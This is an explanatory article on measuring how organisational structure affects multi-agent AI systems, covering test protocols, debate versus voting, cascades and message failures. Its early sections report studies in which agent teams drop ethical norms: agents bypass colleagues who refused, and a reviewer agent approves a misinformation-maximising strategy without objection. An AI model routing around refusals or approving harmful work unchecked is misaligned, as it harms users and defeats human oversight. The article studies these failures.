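The gap varies by model and task. With Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared for proposals and sepsis treatment. For news recommendations, the newer model improved single agents and organisations equally, so the gap didn't change. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1's single agents already had low ethics scores, and GPT-5-mini's teams had trouble even sending emails in the right format.

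### Norms more than beliefs

Earlier examples of collective irrationality mostly involved beliefs that were contradictory or less accurate than the evidence allowed. In the results with Opus 4.1, the organisations instead seem to have struck a different balance between two goals, spending less but missing more cases. If they had only lost information, they should have done worse on both measures, just as a hospital with a worse sepsis test would treat more healthy patients and also miss more sick ones.

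These results therefore concern norms, the standards that limit how a group may pursue its aims. The full-pooling benchmark is little help here, because sharing evidence can't settle how much misinformation is acceptable in exchange for more views. This wasn't a hidden profile either, because every agent in these organisations ran on a model with the same ethical training.

### How a shared norm gets lost

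Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that agents with a narrow part of the task tended to treat it as the whole problem. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those that searched the web or made financial projections did so without considering the ethics. Agents working alone had to think about the whole proposal, and they always discussed its ethics.

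Suppose a bank divides its lending plan among three agents. The first finds that default rates differ by neighbourhood, the second sets interest rates according to default rates, and the third advertises the best rates where they apply. Each has done a reasonable job, but together they may have designed a discriminatory policy. Kotawala's compositional residual arises in a similar way.

In the news software, single agents usually paired a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for unverified sources, while teams mostly relied on a language model alone.

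When some agents in an organisation refused to help with a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on without them. This resembles Sah and Stiglitz's parallel arrangement, in which a project needs only one reviewer's approval. If five agents each had an independent 30% chance of refusing, and any willing agent could finish the job, the whole team would refuse only 0.24% of the time.

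### Why review and extra links didn't help

Shen and colleagues report that simple forms of review didn't close the gap. The software teams required one agent to approve another's work. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that would recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked the agent that had written the ranking program to approve it. The reviewer's own program was more balanced, but the reviewer approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

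Reviewers in these teams tended to run the existing tests and approve whatever passed. This kind of review can't catch harms that the tests don't measure. The Space Shuttle's software testers, by contrast, actively looked for mistakes.

Shen and colleagues also generated 90 versions of the consultancy, each with 3 to 16 agents and a hierarchical, hub-and-spoke, flat or random structure. Changing how many colleagues each agent could email had little effect on the proposals' scores. Hierarchical and hub-and-spoke organisations scored slightly lower on both business value and ethics. The agents' prompts had a clearer effect. Ethics scores rose and business scores fell as more of the agents in an organisation had ordinary prompts rather than prompts that encouraged them to ignore ethics.

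This fits the divided-tasks explanation, because all 90 versions still split the work among several agents. It also makes sense that extra links would do little when agents can leave a critic off their emails. But the explanation rests mainly on reading transcripts. A more direct test would give every specialist the full brief and the same ethical instructions while leaving the division of work unchanged.

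## How to measure what structure does in a multi-agent AI system

Suppose nine AI agents answer 83% of questions correctly when they report through a hierarchy and 86% when they all vote at once. If they used their evidence perfectly, they would get 90.1% right. The hierarchy's structural effect is to lower accuracy by three percentage points compared with voting, since the agents and evidence are the same in both cases.

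The team loses the other 4.1 points even in the single vote. That vote would lose nothing if every agent read and reported its signal correctly, so those points come from the agents' errors. A study that compared only the hierarchy with the ideal would wrongly attribute all 7.1 points to the structure.

### A test protocol

A careful test of structure has six steps.

1. Question each agent alone to find out whether its own beliefs are coherent.
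2. Give the agents private signals whose correct combination is known, such as sensor readings that are right 70% of the time.
3. Assign structures at random, and keep the models, prompts and evidence the same.
4. Ask each agent privately for its answer and its confidence, before and after the discussion.
5. Repeat everything in parallel runs that can't influence one another.
6. Compare the group with a lone agent and with the full-pooling benchmark.

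Artificial signals make it possible to calculate how well the group could have done, which is usually impossible on a real task, though they are less realistic. For numerical estimates, this benchmark can be very simple. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) uses the average of all private signals, which is the best estimate when the signals are unbiased and equally informative. The consensus in the earlier star network differed from this average by 22.4 beans.

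Experimenters should also assign agents to positions at random in each run, or a strong agent that is always at the hub will make the star network look better than it is. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, for example, the agents in the chain speak in a new random order in every run.

Comparing agents' private answers before and after each round shows how discussion changes their accuracy. Suppose that in each round 30% of the agents who are wrong switch to the right answer, and 10% of those who are right switch to a wrong one. A group that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 66% after one round, but a group that starts at 90% falls to 84%. Over further rounds, both groups move towards 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derives this threshold by assuming that the two rates don't depend on how many agents are already right. Agents who follow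 majorities will violate that assumption, but an experimenter can measure both rates again in every round.

Parallel runs matter because teams with the same average accuracy can behave very differently. A team that is right 80% of the time may get the same 80% of questions right in every run, or it may get each question right in four runs out of five, in which case its answers depend on chance differences between runs.

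### How many runs a test needs

Small structural effects are expensive to detect. Take the earlier fall from 90.1% accuracy in a single vote to 88.0% in a layered one. If p₁ and p₂ are these two accuracies, the number of independent runs needed for each structure is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which the structures are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The test therefore needs about 3,500 runs per structure, or 7,000 in total.

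Giving both structures the same signals greatly reduces the number of runs the test needs. The single vote is then right and the layered vote wrong in 3.7% of runs, and the opposite happens in 1.6%. In the rest they agree, so unusually good or bad signals affect both equally. Running about 930 sets of signals through both structures is enough if the agents vote exactly as their signals indicate. Language models add random variation, so testing them takes more sets.

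With 100 independent runs per structure, a test can reliably detect a fall from 90% to about 75%, but not a much smaller fall. Asking 35 questions 100 times each doesn't give 3,500 independent runs, because one odd question affects all 100 of its repetitions.

### A measure for each failure

A group can be accurate on average and still contradict itself, so one score isn't enough. The table matches the failures from earlier sections to measures that would detect them.

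| Failure | Measure |
|---|---|
| The group contradicts itself | Compositional residual of the combined answers |
| It loses evidence | Gap between its accuracy and the full-pooling benchmark |
| Early choices decide the outcome | Divergence from independent choices, and unpredictability across parallel runs |
| One agent has too much influence | Change in the final answer when only that agent's signal changes, and the effective number of estimates |
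| Agents say what they don't believe | Difference between private and public answers |
| Private facts stay private | Share of private facts mentioned, and the accuracy of one agent who has them all |
| Reports lose information on the way up | Accuracy, and caveats kept, at each level |
| The team drops a norm | Separate scores for the goal and the norm, with the same instructions for everyone |

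### Agents who are incoherent alone

Any structure will look bad if its members contradict themselves. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models, which read short records and answered connected questions in separate calls. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a news source is careful. It also thinks a claim is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 40% likely if it isn't. The overall chance that the claim is true should then be

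0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%

If the model's direct answer is 77%, the two answers differ by 0.36 in log odds. The average gap was 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.08, or about 1.5 percentage points, for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, but GLM's mostly appeared in some wordings and not others, so averaging several answers would shrink it. Gemini also had contradictions that persisted in every wording. An experimenter who asks each question only once can't tell these two kinds of inconsistency apart.

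A model can be coherent within one conversation and incoherent across several. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts. When each question had its own chat, they usually found one in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions shared a chat, they found one in 10% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one of 30 with Gemma 4 31B.

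A team of agents is a set of separate chats, so a researcher can isolate the effect of dividing a forecast from the effect of differences between agents by asking one model the same questions, first in one chat and then in several.

Agents' belief updating needs the same check. Filbry and colleagues asked models to identify invented proteins from up to six experiments, with all the necessary probabilities given. Models that answered without reasoning first were far from the correct probabilities, while reasoning models came very close. On a harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded only when it could run code. If the agents in one structure have more room to reason or better tools, that advantage will look like an effect of structure. Using stronger models in one structure creates the same problem, since *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and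 more capable models follow Bayes' rule more closely.

### Extra answers that look like teamwork

Teams also use more computation than single agents. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and from the second round on each reads the others' latest answers. If r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T−1)K(K−1)r

separate answers. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, that is 20. The fair rival for this team is one model that answers 20 times and takes a majority vote.

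Many published gains shrink or disappear in such comparisons. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recalculates the results of an experiment by Choi and colleagues that covered 14 combinations of model and test. On average, single answers were right 67.0% of the time and debates among five agents 71.5% of the time, but a majority vote over the five agents' answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer. In 53 of them, the team no longer did better when the system it was compared with could answer several times.

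If all the agents have the same evidence, discussion can't give them new information, though it may help them think. If their evidence differs, discussion can add information, but a study needs to check that it did. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a hidden-profile test with four options in which debate beat a cheaper set of separate answers but did worse than both guessing and a placebo whose message content didn't match the task. Beating the separate answers therefore didn't show that the agents had combined their facts.

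### Shared errors, changed roles and biased graders

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and different models often do too. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models in which pairs of models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models.

Errors that agents share can be mistaken for harm caused by structure. Suppose one question in ten fools all nine agents, and on the rest each is right 77.8% of the time, independently of the others. Each agent is still right 70% of the time overall, but a single majority vote of all nine is right only 87.3% of the time, compared with 90.1% if all their errors were independent. That loss is bigger than the loss from voting in layers, although nothing is wrong with the structure. Comparing two structures with the same agents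 avoids this mistake.

Roles and prompts often change along with the structure. In the laptop experiment, for example, the two teams' managers read different material. The cleanest test keeps every role and prompt the same and changes only whose output goes to whom.

Even then, the result may hold for just one model. In the fixed-role tests in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), the riskiest structure depended on the model. With Qwen3-VL, harmful outcomes were most common in a star network, at 37%, compared with 20% or 21% in a chain or a complete network. With Llama 70B, the complete network was worst, at 36%. GPT-5.4 stayed at 3% or below in all these structures.

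Language-model graders are another risk, because they may give higher scores to a style that one structure happens to produce, as perhaps happened in the laptop experiment. Gradient Institute warns that a grader can share the blind spots of the model it grades and may favour reasoning like its own. Using questions with known answers avoids the problem. For open-ended work such as reports, the experimenter can hide from the graders which structure produced each output, use graders from unrelated model families and ask people to check a sample.

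### Predicting a cascade from one agent

Designers could do much less testing if they could predict a network's behaviour from a single agent's. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tried this with networks of 1,000 agents running on the small model Mistral 7B. A few agents first shared a political post. The others learned how many of the accounts they followed had shared it, then decided whether to share it too. Those that declined could reconsider when the number rose.

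Baumann and Starnini first measured how single agents respond. For every number of contacts an agent had in their networks, up to 155, and every possible number of those contacts who had shared a post, they asked the model 200 times whether it would share the post too. This took about two million queries per post. They found that the fraction of contacts who shared a post is not enough to predict whether an agent will share it. An agent who saw two of its ten contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time, while one who saw 20 of 100 share it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

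If f(m,k) is the chance of sharing at one such decision, the chance that an agent has shared by the time m contacts have is

1 − [1−f(1,k)] × [1−f(2,k)] × … × [1−f(m,k)]

For example, if an agent has a 20% chance of sharing after one contact shares and, if it still hasn't shared, a 50% chance after a second contact does, its overall chance of sharing is 60% (1 − 0.8 × 0.5).

Baumann and Starnini put these probabilities into a standard theory of cascades. The predictions closely matched the full simulations on three kinds of network, including how many initial sharers a post needed to reach half of the agents. In networks with large hubs, this number ranged from 5.6% to 14.7% of all agents, depending on the post.

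Predictions that ignored how many contacts each agent had were very inaccurate. When Baumann and Starnini averaged responses across agents with few and many contacts, the theory wrongly predicted that a tiny number of initial sharers would set off a huge cascade in the networks with hubs. For a post about gun rights in a sparse network, the predicted reach was up to 50 percentage points too low.

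The accurate predictions are less impressive than they seem because the measurements covered everything that could affect the agents' decisions. These agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that accurate predictions were to be expected. The method would need many more measurements for agents that remember past exchanges or read one another's arguments, and nobody has shown that it stays practical for them. Still, the study gives a good reason to test an agent with the number of contacts it will actually have.

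### Reading failures off the network

A cheaper idea is to predict problems from the network alone. Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, start with a matrix P of the weights agents give one another, like the one in DeGroot's model. They then calculate

M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + …

which adds up the influence that travels along routes of every length. I is the identity matrix, and γ = 0.9 makes longer routes count less.

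The study used M's spectral radius, which measures how far repeated influence can build up, to predict total error. It used M's condition number, which measures how sensitive a system is to small changes, to predict how much an early disturbance would change the final result. The experiment ran 100 trials for each structure, in which agents running on Qwen2.5-7B updated a number and two other values over 12 steps.

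| Structure | Spectral radius | Average total error | Condition number | Average effect of a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 2,094 | 9.95 | 238 |
| Complete network | 10 | 1,241 | 13.0 | 247 |
| Star | 10 | 1,184 | 28.6 | 444 |

The errors were the reverse of what the spectral radius predicted. The chain should have been the most stable but had by far the largest error. Parks and Alharthi attribute this to each agent in the chain passing its mistakes directly to the next, while the other structures combine the work of four agents at every step. This is plausible, but it means the structures also differed in how many answers they used, as happens when a debate is compared with a single answer.

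The condition number ranked the disturbances correctly, but with only three structures a random order would be right one time in six, and the difference between 238 and 247 could easily be chance. A third measure, meant to predict how quickly agents agree, wrongly ranked the complete network ahead of the star. Parks and Alharthi acknowledge that three structures give almost no statistical power, so their advice to rank designs by condition number is premature.

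Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, use structure to diagnose failures after they happen. In 851 records of agent teams at work, they found a strong association between structure and type of failure (χ² = 409.9). Agents in layered teams were more likely to withhold or ignore information, centralised teams had more trouble checking their work, and teams with a shared message pool tended to drift from the specification.

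All 256 layered records came from the system ChatDev, all 165 centralised ones from Magentic and all 430 with a shared pool from MetaGPT. These systems differ in their prompts and roles as well as their structure, and any of these differences could explain the pattern. The researchers also did 408 runs with four structures in one piece of software, which is a much better design, but they planted faults in most of those runs and say only that the patterns were broadly consistent.

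Telling a small language model how a team is structured and how that structure usually fails raised its diagnostic score from 0.173 to 0.350 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 961 runs, with planted faults and a different mix of systems, the score rose only from 0.304 to 0.321. Much of the larger gain may therefore have come from knowing how three particular programs tend to fail.

### Lost and damaged messages

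Deliberately breaking one message at a time is a more direct way to learn what a connection does. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, did this in three kinds of team:

- In the sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the final decision.
- The flat team is the same but has an extra link that takes the worker's evidence straight to the final agent.
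- In the hierarchical team, a supervisor instructs the worker, checks the evidence and decides.

Using three language models, the teams worked on 100 tasks, such as managing a website or fixing software. In 15,882 runs, a message went missing, arrived late or had the wrong content. In those runs, the flat team still succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the sequential team and 3.2% for the hierarchical one.

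The extra link explains most of this advantage. When the worker's evidence got lost on its way to the next agent, the flat team's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential team's. When the request to the worker got lost, the difference was at most half a point, because there was no evidence for the extra link to carry. Although their roles differed, the sequential and hierarchical teams did almost equally badly, so having a boss made little difference here.

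Changing the language model fixed between 0.2% and 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the flat team fixed 19.3% to 27.0%. But the scoring probably exaggerates the effect of structure. Some tasks counted as successful only if the final agent had received the required evidence, and in one Reddit task the team failed despite giving the right answer. Under this rule, a team with only one route for evidence will almost certainly fail if that evidence gets lost.

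An extra link also gives little protection against damage that nobody notices. When part of a message was missing but the rest was readable, 76% of the resulting failures gave no warning at the time. Across all fault types, such silent failures happened in 17.6% of the sequential team's runs and 16.6% of the flat team's. Zhou and colleagues found that checking the evidence and requesting it again could help. In one test, this rescued all 18 sequential runs when only the first delivery was faulty, but none when the replacement was faulty too.

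### Better models or better rules

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) compares two remedies for a failing team, a more capable model and a better institution for handling information. An institution here is a set of rules about who sees what, which reports count as evidence, how the shared record changes and how the deciding agent receives that record.

Han tested many of the rules in both a working and a broken version, with the same steps in each. If the working version raises accuracy from 40% to 80% and the broken one raises it to 55%, the rule itself accounts for only 25 points of the gain, and the extra steps account for the other 15.

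| Failure | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facts never come together | Divide all the clues among the agents and collect them in one table | Small model beats a larger one by 58 points |
| Bad or repeated reports count as evidence | Check each report against its source | Small model beats a larger one by 68 points when reports repeat an error |
| Agents misreport what they know | Audit 10% of reports | Accuracy rises from 26.5% to 53.5% in a simulation |
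| The deciding agent can't use the evidence well | Present the same passages in order instead of as a structured record | Accuracy rises by 6.7 points |

The small model was Llama 3.1 8B and the larger one was Llama 3.3 70B, and both could make the same number of calls. In the clue puzzle, 16 clues identified one of 12 answers. The small model's team was right 26% of the time when three agents received two clues each, 96% when they received four each, and 100% when four agents split all 16. A more capable model can reason better about the clues it has, but it can't work out what the missing clues contain.

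In the simulation, auditing helped 13.5 points more than making the agents moderately better informed. Penalties for false reports didn't help when the auditor couldn't tell which reports were false. Han couldn't confirm these results with language models, because they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions. Rules for keeping a shared record up to date had weak effects, with a clear benefit in only one of three models.

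More capable models sometimes did not need the rules. In three puzzles where the raw records contained everything needed, the rules helped DeepSeek V3.2 a great deal, Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat and Claude Sonnet 4.6 not at all. Each result comes from only ten paired tests, but the results suggest that a rule can become redundant when an agent already has the information and can organise it alone.

The clue puzzle may also overstate the benefit of the rules. Software checked the agents' reports and put them into a table, so the small model had less to do than the larger one. Giving the larger model all 16 clues in a single prompt would show how much of the 58-point gap came from bringing the facts together and how much from the software's help.
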